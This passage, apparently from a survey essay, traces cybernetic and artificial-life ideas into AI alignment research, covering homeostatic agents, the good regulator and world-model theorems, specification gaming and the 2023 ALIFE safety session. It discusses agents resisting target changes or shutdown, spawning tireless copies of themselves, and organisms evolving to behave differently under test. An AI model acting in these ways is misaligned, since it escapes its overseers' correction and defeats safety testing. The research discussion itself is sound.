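A commenter on the essay raised a different objection, about an AI that wants 100 paperclips but finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. Such an AI would not bother to build a fortress itself, but it could rent a server and run a copy of its own program with the laziness removed. The copy would work tirelessly to make the paperclips more secure. Having other goals would not prevent this, because the original AI could attend to them while the copy built the fortress.

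*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the objection to an AI that doesn't mind work but stops when the job is done. Such an AI might find building a harder-working mind about as easy as doing the job itself. The page predicts that developers could train a language model to act lazy and easily satisfied, but that the behavior would not last in an AI able to develop miracle cures. The excerpted argument is a prediction that is not based on an experiment.

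Pihlakas agrees that an AI might build such a helper, but disputes that it could do so without penalty. The first AI would be accountable for the helper's actions, so any harm they did to its other targets would count against it. This reply is more convincing for a homeostatic AI than for a lazy one. A lazy AI is penalised only for its own effort, which a helper saves, whereas a target for a building's total energy use also covers the energy the helper uses. But the AI has to foresee what the helper will do, and the helper might still exploit anything the targets leave out.

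Pihlakas therefore regards homeostasis as necessary for safety but not sufficient. Another commenter supported the approach for agents that have roughly human intelligence and speed and cannot make large numbers of copies of themselves. Those limits would exclude the most worrying cases. Pihlakas plans a gridworld in which an agent can create either well-behaved helpers or runaway maximisers, and must learn to create only the helpers.

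### Changing the targets

An agent that has met its target can still have reasons to resist its operators. If they want to lower its paperclip target from 100 to 50, it has a reason to prevent the change, which would leave it 50 paperclips short of its current target, with a score of −2,500. It may also have a reason to resist being switched off. A heating system, for example, has to keep working to hold a room at 20 degrees, and the room will get cold if someone turns it off. In this respect, an agent that has to maintain a quantity could be harder to interrupt than one that has a single task to finish.

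Pihlakas's proposal tries to avoid this by having the agent expect its targets to change. One way would be to score the agent at each moment against the target its operators have set at that moment. The agent would then have no reason to defend the old target, but it could gain by influencing the new one. If the room was at 15 degrees and the target was 20, the agent could get a perfect score by persuading everyone to ask for 15.

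According to the essay, the agent must neither resist nor cause such changes, but researchers still have to work out and test the details. A target for being agreeable would help, although the agent could trade it off against its other targets. In November 2025, Pihlakas was still planning a test in which some agents could change the objectives of others, and those agents could obstruct the changes. The claim that homeostatic agents are easier to correct is therefore supported mainly by argument so far.

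### From survival to specification

The alignment proposals kept the idea that an agent can have several needs, each with an upper and a lower limit, and can rest when it has met them all. They dropped the homeostat's random search and its simple design, which reacted only after something had gone wrong. An agent that plans ahead can protect its targets much better, but it can also build defenses and helpers to do so.

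Limits also serve a different purpose in the alignment work. Ashby's essential variables matter because an animal dies if they stray too far. In Pihlakas's gridworlds, an agent with too little food loses points, and in the paperclip example the target has nothing to do with the agent's survival. These set points represent what a designer wants. A badly wrong temperature set point will probably kill an animal before it can pass the fault on, but an AI could meet a badly chosen target perfectly for years and would depend on people to notice the mistake and correct it.

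## What did alignment theory take from cybernetic theorems about regulators?

People can correct an AI's badly chosen goal only if they know what that goal is. Alignment researchers want to find this out by examining the AI itself, along with what it has learned about the world. Some of the mathematics they use began as cybernetic theorems about what a regulator needs in order to succeed. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room.

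### Limits on control

Ashby's law of requisite variety, which dates from the 1950s, limits a regulator by the number of responses it has. Suppose a disturbance turns a dial to one of eight positions, and the regulator tries to turn it back to zero. With eight responses, from no turn to seven steps back, it always succeeds. If it can only leave the dial alone or turn it back one step, the best it can do is merge neighbouring positions in pairs, so the dial still ends up in at least four different places. In general:

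number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

In bits, this is 3 − 1 = 2. The law assumes that if the regulator always gave the same response, different disturbances would lead to different outcomes.

The regulator also has to see the disturbance. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much this information is worth. They compared a controller that observes the system with one that acts blindly, and proved that each bit the controller gathers can lower the system's entropy by at most one extra bit:

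entropy removed ≤ most that blind control can remove + information gathered

Suppose a switch is up or down with equal chance, and a controller wants it down. The starting entropy is 1 bit.

| What the controller does | Information gathered (bits) | Final entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the switch or leaves it, without looking | 0 | 1 |
| Flips it if a sensor reads "up", but the sensor is wrong one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.47 |
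| Flips it if a perfect sensor reads "up" | 1 | 0 |
| Pushes it down, without looking | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the switch ends up in the wrong position one time in ten. The entropy falls by 0.53 bits, which is exactly the information the sensor provides. In the last row, pushing the switch down has the same result wherever it started, so looking first adds nothing. Similarly, an off-switch stops a machine whatever the machine was doing.

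In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd trace the idea of using information to reduce entropy back to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary device that makes a gas more orderly by tracking its particles. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) discusses the limit and applies an information-theoretic account of control to a practical engineering problem, reducing drag in a turbulent flow.

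### The good regulator theorem

These limits apply to what a regulator can sense and do. Conant and Ashby tried to show what it must contain in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). Designers of complex regulators, such as air traffic control systems, often began by building a model of the system to be regulated, but they had no proof that they needed one. Conant and Ashby wanted to prove that the model was "compulsory". They also hoped to give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain regulates its owner's chances of survival.

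Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that respond to the cause of a problem before it does any harm. A cow's brain can raise the cow's body heat after its blood cools, but if icy air blows past, the cow's skin senses the cold and its blood temperature rises without falling first. Ashby's homeostat could react only after something had gone wrong, a method Conant and Ashby called primitive and inferior.

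In the theorem, the state of the system, S, and the regulator's response, R, together determine an outcome, Z. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Suppose that in one state, a regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Over all states, A happens 60% of the time and B 40%, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the regulator always chose A in that state, the split might become 70% to 30%, and the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. The original regulator was therefore not the best possible.

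So in any state, all the responses an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. A designer can keep one of them and drop the others without changing that outcome. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model of the system.

This is a very weak sense of "model". If closing a window keeps a room dry in all weather, a regulator that always closes the window is optimal, and its rule counts as a model of the weather even though it carries no information about it. In the proof, the regulator also sees the system's state directly, so a regulator that just copied its input could count as a model too. Low entropy can also be undesirable, since a heating system that leaves a house freezing every day produces a perfectly predictable outcome. Despite the paper's title, the theorem does not cover every good regulator. Conant and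 Ashby acknowledged that some equally good ones are not models, but dismissed these as unnecessarily complex.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the theorem has had more than 1,700 citations and that people still debate what it shows. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial.

### Making the regulator remember

The alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to repair the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He judged the regulator by expected utility, meaning how well outcomes met its goals on average, instead of by low entropy. He also let the regulator see only partial evidence about the system. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each possible state and based its decision on those probabilities, though a simple rule could produce the same decisions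 without the calculation. The same essay includes a simpler version, in which the regulator has partial evidence but still aims for low entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends that version by allowing for chance in how the outcome depends on the state and the response.

To show that a regulator must store information, Wentworth considered a case where the evidence arrives before the task. For example, someone looks at the sky in the morning and later makes a decision that depends on the chance of rain.

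| Morning sky | Chance of rain | Take an umbrella? (yes if over 50%) | Cancel the picnic? (yes if over 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20% | No | No |
| Cloudy | 60% | Yes | No |
| Black | 90% | Yes | Yes |

If the only possible question is about the umbrella, the person can forget whether the sky was cloudy or black. If either question might come up, they have to remember which of the three skies they saw.

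Wentworth's theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions, has to store its early evidence until it learns the task, and stores as little as possible. The possible tasks must also be varied enough that whenever two pieces of evidence imply different probabilities, at least one task calls for a different decision. The stored information must then correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's states, given the evidence. These probabilities are the same kind of object as the belief states that Shai and colleagues found in small transformers.

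The theorem determines which differences the regulator has to remember, but not how it records them. The person could write down "clear", "cloudy" and "black", or 1, 2 and 3. Training a neural network fits the same outline, since the training data come first, the weights store information from them, and a user's request arrives later. But trained networks do not make perfect decisions or store as little as possible. Someone who remembered every cloud would decide just as well but would store much more than a model of the rain.

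### World models in competent agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals has learned a world model, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. This result limits Rodney Brooks's argument that the world is its own best model, so a robot could act intelligently by reacting to it without representing it internally.

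The proof assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and does not choose its actions at random. It can be given any goal of up to n steps, including one that any of several sequences of steps would satisfy. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

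To extract the model, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent must push it ten times, but first it presses one of two buttons. Pressing the left button is a bet that the door will open at most k times, and pressing the right button is a bet that it will open more than k times.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
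|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal agent switches buttons when k reaches 7. From this alone, the observer can work out that the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes, without examining the door or the inside of the agent. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result produces a complete world model. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in each probability, p, is at most:

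√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the sticky door, an optimal agent that can handle goals of 101 steps gives an error of at most 0.065. An agent that succeeds only half as often gives an error of at most 0.092, so even a fairly unreliable agent that can manage long tasks must have learned a good deal. But for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit on the optimal agent's error is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem while knowing almost nothing about rare events, including disasters.

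It also guarantees nothing about an agent that optimizes only for its next step. To open a door in one step, for example, an agent must pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to know how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell as the agents became competent at longer goals.

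### Which assumptions matter

Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state. This surprising result applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true state of the world. In the proof, the agent can do as well as possible by choosing the right first action and then moving at random, and it may reach its goal without ever knowing that it has.

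Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals referred only to its own observations could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. When part of the world is hidden, the theorem therefore depends on goals that refer to more than the agent's observations, whereas Klyubin and colleagues had defined empowerment from the agent's own point of view.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires only that agents perform well on average, and also covers agents with partial information. A bet on an event reveals only whether the agent treats the event as more or less likely than not. Offering the agent a choice between the event and lotteries with different odds reveals the probability it assigns. Nayebi stresses that an agent need not learn any distinction that its tasks never test, such as the one between cloudy and black skies when the only question is whether to take an umbrella.

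*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that have to discover which world they are in, unlike the agents in most of this work. For example, two buildings might have identical lobbies, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that reliably finds the exit in both must arrive in the lobby with different memories in each building. If it turns the wrong way at most 5% of the time in each, the probability distributions of its memory states in the two buildings can overlap by at most 10%.

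AI developers already use the world-model theorem much as Conant and Ashby hoped designers would use theirs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models, and gives this as a reason to train a language model to simulate the environments agents work in. The theorem gives only limited support for this, because it implies that a sufficiently competent agent already has a world model, but not that training one separately is the best way to make an agent competent.

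### Beliefs as interpretations

Artificial life researchers had a different reason to doubt Conant and Ashby. They had built many simple robots that did their tasks with no apparent model. Some responded by asking when an observer can consistently describe a physical system as having beliefs. This approach draws on Simon McGregor's work on "as-if" agency and on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we often predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

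*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) formally defines what it means to interpret a system as a Bayesian reasoner. An observer assigns a set of probabilities to each internal state of the system. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the state, the new state's probabilities are the ones that Bayesian inference would give.

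A machine that counts heads and tails can be interpreted as holding different beliefs. Suppose it has counted three heads and one tail. If an observer assumes the machine started with no idea how biased the coin was, it now expects heads with a probability of 67%. If another observer assumes it started out fairly confident that the coin was fair, the probability is 54%. Both interpretations follow the rules of probability after every toss, and nothing in the machine shows which is right.

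Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, including Manuel Baltieri, applied the idea to regulators in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). They used a simpler kind of belief, a list of the states the world might be in, with no probabilities. For example, a pump might have to keep the water in a tank between levels 1 and 4. It is always either filling or draining the tank, and it changes the level by 1 each minute. A float switches the pump to draining when it touches a contact at level 4, and to filling when it touches another at level 1.

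An observer can interpret the pump as believing that the level is 1, 2 or 3 when it is filling, and 2, 3 or 4 when it is draining. If the pump is filling, the level a minute later must be 2, 3 or 4. If the float then touches the upper contact, the level must be 4, which is on the list for draining. If it touches neither contact, the level must be 2 or 3, both on the list for filling. The same reasoning works when the pump is draining, so the beliefs always update consistently.

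Virgo and colleagues proved that, in deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, an observer can always interpret an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings if the agent can keep itself and those surroundings within a chosen set of good states. Under this interpretation, the agent updates its beliefs consistently and acts so that its goal stays satisfied.

The theorem applies to every good regulator, but the regulator's model can be trivial. A doorstop succeeds at holding a door open, so an observer can credit it with believing that the door is open. This belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change as evidence rules out suspects. Virgo and colleagues place many of the simple robots from artificial life between these extremes.

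The observer has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. Only some of these choices give a consistent interpretation, but often more than one does. The pump keeps the water between levels 1 and 4, so its goal could be to prevent a flood, to stop the tank running dry, or both.

### Reading an AI's goals

The two lines of work are compatible, and Virgo and colleagues suggest that theirs could provide a foundation for work like that of Richens and colleagues. But they differ in what they offer someone trying to find an AI's goals. Richens and colleagues point out that their method completes a set of three methods, each of which uses two pieces of information to find a third.

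| Method | What the researcher starts with | What the researcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Behaviour |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and behaviour | Goal |
| World-model recovery | Goal and behaviour | World model |

Someone worried about an AI's hidden goals cannot take its goal as given, and the same behaviour can fit different combinations of goals and beliefs. In the door example with k = 5, suppose the agent presses the left button, betting on at most five openings. It might want to succeed and believe that the door opens only 30% of the time, or it might want to fail and correctly believe that the door opens 70% of the time. Testing other values of k would tell these two apart. No such test could identify an agent that pursued every goal it received during testing but would pursue something else afterwards.

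Looking inside the system provides more evidence, but researchers still have to interpret it. They often train a second, simpler model, called a probe, to translate a network's internal activity into features of the world. Richens and colleagues note that this can make it unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or the two together. Virgo and colleagues would expect some such ambiguity, because in their theory a system's beliefs always depend partly on how someone chooses to describe it.

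If they are right, a search for an AI's one true goal may have no single answer, even with complete access to its internals. The internals would still help researchers predict what the AI would do. Suppose a storm raises the water to level 5 while the pump is filling. The float is now above the upper contact, so the pump keeps filling. An observer who thought the pump's goal was to prevent floods would have predicted the opposite, while someone who had studied the wiring would have been right. Researchers can test a goal they attribute to an AI in a similar way, by finding situations in which rival goals lead to different predictions and using the system's internals to work out what it would do.

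### From survival to assigned goals

Alignment theorists kept the cybernetic idea that a regulator's success limits what its internal structure can be, and made it much stronger by requiring success at many different goals instead of low entropy. A fixed response might be enough for Conant and Ashby's regulator, which had only one goal. Wentworth's regulator and Richens and colleagues' agent must be ready for many goals, so they have to learn more about the world.

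The goals now come from outside the agent, as in Pihlakas's proposals. The agent in the world-model theorem pursues whatever goal it receives, and nothing happens to it if it fails. Virgo and colleagues kept closer to Ashby. Their theorem also covers an organism that regulates its own body, and it implies that an observer can interpret such an organism as having beliefs about its surroundings. But in their theory, too, the observer decides what counts as success. They suggest that biology might offer a reason to prefer counting as good all the states in which the system still exists.

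## Who carried these ideas into safety research, and how closely did the communities meet?

Wentworth named Conant and Ashby's theorem in the title of his essay repairing it, so the source of the idea is clear. Other influences are harder to trace. People who worry about similar machines can arrive at similar arguments independently, so a resemblance between two papers does not show that one author had read the other. Credits, citations, shared authors and conference records are better evidence of influence.

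### Warnings from inside the two fields

Researchers in cybernetics and artificial life warned about their own machines long before AI safety was a field. Norbert Wiener, whose anti-aircraft work had helped to start cybernetics, gave such a warning in a lecture in December 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can produce things people have not put into them. Draughts programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. Such a program compared the games it had won with those it had lost, and changed how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. The programmer had written the learning rule but could not foresee the tactics it would produce.

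Wiener's main worry came from feedback theory. A person supervising a machine is part of a control loop, which works only if information about the machine arrives in time. Wiener compared the supervisor of a very fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot feel the position of their own body. An off-switch is little use to someone who does not yet know they should press it. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

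Wiener argued that if people cannot intervene in time, they must make sure beforehand that they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire". A machine trained on war games, for instance, might win on points in a way that the country does not survive. Alignment writers have since quoted these passages because they closely match their own concerns. Wiener is therefore a forerunner, but the quotations do not show that these writers' arguments began with his 1960 paper.

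Thirty years later, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alietta Belin made a bolder forecast in *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990). They expected organisms of human design to emerge within 50 to 100 years, as robots, chemical systems or computer programs. These organisms would reproduce and might eventually edit their own designs. A giraffe cannot pass on a neck that it has stretched, but an artificial organism that understood its own program could build an improvement directly into its offspring, which would make evolution much faster.

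Farmer and Belin were especially afraid of self-reproducing weapons, which people might be unable to dismantle even if they all agreed to. They wanted treaties to prevent such weapons before anyone built them. They also pointed out that people would choose the "innate drives" of artificial organisms, at least at first. They wrote that responsible researchers already kept their evolving programs inside specialised simulated environments, from which they could not escape into the computer's operating system. A recent motive for this precaution was a virus that had brought computers at many American universities and laboratories to a standstill in 1988.

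This comes close to the modern alignment problem, but Farmer and Belin were more relaxed about what might follow humanity. They argued that no species lasts forever and that humanity could be proud of wise successors. In their summary, they wrote that artificial organisms could be "either the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity". Klyubin and colleagues proposed an innate drive 15 years later, but they did so to explain how an animal without a task could judge its situation, not to make artificial organisms safe.

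### From conference stories to specification gaming

The best-documented route into safety research starts with stories that digital evolution researchers told each other at conferences. In digital evolution, a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with small random changes, and some leave more copies than others. The researcher often chooses which ones using a fitness function, a score meant to reflect what the researcher wants. The results were often absurd, and most were never published, because a researcher who found a loophole in the score usually closed it and ran the experiment again.

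Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected these stories for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) by asking for them on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with their submitters as co-authors. They wanted to preserve an oral tradition and to convince biologists that digital evolution could be as inventive as natural evolution.

One of the stories comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures instead became tall and rigid and reached a high speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

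Peter Krcah later had the same trouble twice while breeding creatures to jump. The first score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into motionless towers. To prevent this, Krcah instead measured how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold because the creatures had become long poles with heavy heads, which toppled head first and swung their feet into the air instead of jumping.

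The second story is more worrying for anyone who tests AI systems, and it involved no fitness function to exploit. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that compete to copy themselves. They could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and Ofria wanted to prevent this kind of improvement so he could study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

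Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise again. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line and removing any organism, as it ran, that would have outpaced its ancestors.

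Deleting the organisms that failed the test favoured any that behaved differently during it, even though none of them understood it. The same could happen if a developer kept retraining an AI model until it passed a safety test, although experiments on AI models would have to show how often it does.

In April 2018, a month after the collection appeared, Victoria Krakovna, who also worked on relative reachability, published a list of examples of specification gaming. Safety researchers use this term when a system does what its objective literally specifies but not what the designer intended. The list began with 30 examples, and anyone could submit more. A later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, with entries from as late as 2021. Fourteen of the 62 cite Lehman and colleagues as the source or the authors, including the entries for Sims's falling creatures, Krcah's poles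 and Ofria's organisms.

Some entries on the list came from artificial life by other routes. In a simulated world that Larry Yaeger described in 1994, creatures needed energy to survive but used none to give birth. One species evolved to sit still, mate and eat its children. Another entry comes from a 2008 paper that Christoph Salge wrote with colleagues before his work on empowerment. They evolved computer players for a strategy game, and players that lost were more likely to be removed from the population. Several players evolved ways to crash the game.

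This influence is unusually easy to prove because the list has a column for credits. It is less clear how much it changed anyone's research. The examples have mostly been useful in argument, because people who hear about one loophole tend to suggest closing it, and that is harder to suggest after hearing about 62.

Lehman and colleagues admired the stories as examples of creativity, while safety researchers collected them as examples of failure. DeepMind (2020) put both on one spectrum. Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which surprised Go experts, is at one end. A robot arm that was supposed to stack one Lego block on another is at the other end. Its reward depended on the height of the first block's bottom face, so it flipped that block upside down. DeepMind's researchers knew of no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart, although the difference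 lies in whether the designer specified the task correctly.

### The meeting in Sapporo

The two communities met in July 2023 at ALIFE 2023, the international artificial life conference in Sapporo, Japan. Simon McGregor and Chris Buckley of the University of Sussex and Rory Greig of DeepMind organised a special session called "(In)human Values and Artificial Agency". According to ALIFE 2023's *Special Sessions*, the session accepted technical, philosophical and opinion papers with some link to both artificial life and AI safety. The organisers particularly wanted to attract safety researchers who would not normally have considered the conference, and offered $500 for the best presentation.

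Greig was a research engineer in AI safety who had published a paper at the artificial life conference ALIFE 2021. Commenting online as rorygreig, Greig explained that the organisers thought artificial life researchers might have a lot to contribute to safety. One of Greig's interests was Lenia, a simulated world in which every point on a grid changes smoothly according to its neighbours. Patterns in Lenia can hold together and move around like simple organisms. Greig thought these patterns might be useful for studying what makes something an agent, but admitted being drawn to them mainly because they were fascinating and fun.

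ALIFE 2023's *Timetable* and the conference proceedings together give seven contributions to the session, besides McGregor's introduction.

| Presenter or authors | Title, shortened where long | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Simon McGregor | Is ChatGPT Really Disembodied? | Talk |
| Seth Bullock and colleagues | Detecting and Classifying Degradation in Robotic Swarms | Talk |
| Erwan Plantec and colleagues | Flow-Lenia | Talk |
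| Abootaleb Safdari | From Basic Empathy to Basic Trust in Human-Robot Relation | Talk |
| Cristiano Calì | Free will and algorithms | Talk |
| Charles Wan | Timescales, Levels of Organization, and Multi-objective Agents | Poster |
| Nora Ammann and Clem von Stengel | A Naturalised Account of Planning Across Intelligent Systems | Poster |

None of these titles mentions empowerment, predictive information or homeostasis, but ALIFE 2023's *Preface* (2023) and table of contents list related papers elsewhere at the conference, including one on homeostasis in living tissue and another on robot swarms that evolve by minimising surprise. Polani and Salge, who had proposed human empowerment as a guide for robots, co-authored a poster on how noise affects the emergence of social norms. It was in a session on modelling human behaviour, which also included a paper on regulating future AI systems. Joel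 Lehman gave a keynote, but in a session on playfulness. The safety session therefore did more to introduce people to each other than to pass on the ideas that had already reached alignment.

The same organisers ran a workshop the next day, "Values in the machine: AI Alignment and ALife", in two 80-minute slots. According to ALIFE 2023's *Workshops*, it was meant to introduce alignment concepts to artificial life researchers and let the two groups exchange ideas. John Wentworth gave a talk of about 20 minutes to encourage the audience to work on questions about agency that matter for alignment. Greig enjoyed the talk and was pleasantly surprised by how well the audience responded, but Greig was an organiser, and a good reception does not show that anyone took up the questions afterwards. Wentworth had taken up ideas from the field before meeting its researchers, since the essay on the good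 regulator theorem dates from 2021.

Emily Dardaman, a researcher at the consulting firm BCG's Henderson Institute, spoke that afternoon on a closing panel about how artificial life looks from outside the field. In *Controlling creations*, a blog post about the day, Dardaman (2023) complained that the field was racing to create powerful new forms of life, but "we're not talking much about ensuring they don't break badly". Dardaman also compared the situation to *Jurassic Park* and quoted Farmer and Belin's warning, so at least one person at the conference knew of it.

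The conference as a whole supports the complaint, although there was an alignment workshop that day and Dardaman's post singled out Wentworth and Ammann as people to know. Only six of the 142 accepted papers and abstracts in the proceedings, about 4%, appear under the safety session, and Flow-Lenia appears under playfulness. In their preface, the editors discuss ChatGPT at some length, but mainly as a puzzle about minds and bodies, and they call current AI models "incredible but still, we believe, empty shells". Someone who holds that view has less reason to worry about what goals such models might have.

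In their call for papers, the organisers treated artificial life as a source of ideas for making AI safe. Dardaman instead wanted researchers to control the artificial life they were making, which was closer to what Farmer and Belin had asked for.

### After 2023

It is unclear whether the session had a direct successor in 2024. At the 2025 conference in Kyoto, Emily Dolson and a colleague organised a workshop on reaching the wider public. In their announcement, *Societal Outreach Initiatives for Artificial Life*, they asked whether the field had a "marketing problem", since its influence remained largely within academia after four decades. This limited reach may help explain why alignment researchers often met these ideas through other fields. In Sapporo, Dardaman had similarly urged researchers to invest in communication if they wanted to reach policymakers.

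The 2026 ALIFE conference took place in Waterloo, Canada, in August. Complexity Digest's *ALIFE 2026* (2026) gives its theme as "Living and Lifelike Complex Adaptive Systems" and lists Chrystopher Nehaniv, one of the inventors of empowerment, and Christoph Salge among the editors of the proceedings. Two of the people behind the original work on empowerment were therefore still helping to run the artificial life community while machine-learning researchers were developing the idea for AI assistants. The editors dedicated the volume to Inman Harvey, who had died that year and whose doubts about machine goals are relevant to the question of what an agent has at stake.

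There is little sign that funding moved people between the fields on any scale. The $500 prize was a token amount. A more substantial source was PIBBSS, originally short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, which offers fellowships to researchers. Nora Ammann, who presented a poster in the safety session, founded it to study parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. Some of the people who found belief states inside small transformers worked there, which connects PIBBSS to one of the ideas that reached alignment. But the theory behind that work, computational mechanics, comes from physics, so this is not an example of a fellowship turning an artificial life researcher into a safety researcher.

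### Direct and indirect citations

The links between empowerment research and AI safety are clearer from citations and shared authors than from conferences. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv developed empowerment at the University of Hertfordshire, and some safety researchers cited the Hertfordshire work directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites Salge, Glackin and Polani's survey for the measure, and Mohamed and Rezende's deep-learning paper for what agents do when they maximise it. Turner and colleagues also cite the survey when they compare empowerment with their own measure of power.

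Polani was the first link in work on AI assistants, as a co-author of Du and colleagues' paper, which brought human empowerment into machine learning. Myers and colleagues then used Du and colleagues' method as a baseline and replaced channel capacity with effective empowerment, which depends on what a person actually does. Song and colleagues applied effective empowerment to language-model agents, and Yang and colleagues applied it to bystanders. A researcher who learns about empowerment from these later papers can therefore start with a measure that lacks part of the original definition, even if the bibliography includes the 2005 papers.

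| Idea in safety research | Link to the older field | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of specification gaming | Lehman and colleagues named in 14 of 62 entries | Credit |
| Penalising an AI's empowerment | Hertfordshire survey | Citation |
| Assistants that maximise human empowerment | Polani | Shared author |
| What a regulator must remember | Conant and Ashby's theorem | Named in the title |
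| Belief states in transformers | Mathematics shared with predictive information | Common background in physics |
| Machines given the wrong purpose | Wiener's 1960 paper | Resemblance, noticed later |

A citation proves only that the authors knew of a paper by the time they finished writing their own. They may have built on it, or they may have had the same idea independently and found the paper later while looking for related work. Shared authorship is stronger evidence of influence, because Polani could explain to his co-authors in person what the measure was for. The definition still changed, since Du and colleagues counted the final states of the world, while Polani's earlier papers had used an agent's sensor readings.

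## Can a machine with nothing at stake have goals, and would giving it stakes make it safer?

People rewrote the formulas for empowerment and homeostasis several times as these ideas moved into alignment research. Some artificial life researchers make the more basic objection that no formula can give a machine a goal of its own. An animal dies if it fails to regulate its temperature, but a program that fails to keep a "temperature" variable in range only gets a lower score and keeps running. If the objection is right, fears that AI systems will want to take over could be misplaced. The objection has also led some researchers to propose machines that do have something to lose.

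### Whose goal is it?

The objection comes from enactivism, the view that purposes and meaning arise from a living system's activity of keeping itself going. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, applied this view to robots, building on the philosopher Hans Jonas and on a 2003 paper by Ezequiel Di Paolo. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. A system can act as though it had a goal when the goal belongs to someone else. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because a person set it to 20.
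2. Adding an internal signal for "good" and "bad" does not change this, because the designer chose the signal too.
3. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps acting. It must constantly take in energy and rebuild itself.
4. Anything in that position has a concern of its own, which is to go on existing. Other things then matter to it because they help or threaten it.
5. Today's robots and programs exist whether or not they do anything, so nothing matters to them.

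Roboticists had often tried to give robots motives by adding input signals. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two extra inputs, labeled "hunger" and "thirst". The inputs affect what the robot does, but only an observer connects them with food and water. If a programmer renamed them "boredom" and "envy", the robot would behave exactly as before.

The contrast between organisms and machines comes from Jonas's critique of cybernetics. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful because feedback keeps correcting its course. Jonas replied that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, while an organism has to keep going "because to be going is its very existence".

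The most doubtful step is from having a fragile existence to caring about continuing to exist. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge in a footnote that this does not strictly follow, and suggest judging the step by how coherent a theory it makes possible. A candle flame is a difficult case for them. It lasts only while it keeps burning, and it draws in the air it needs, but few people would say it cares whether it goes out.

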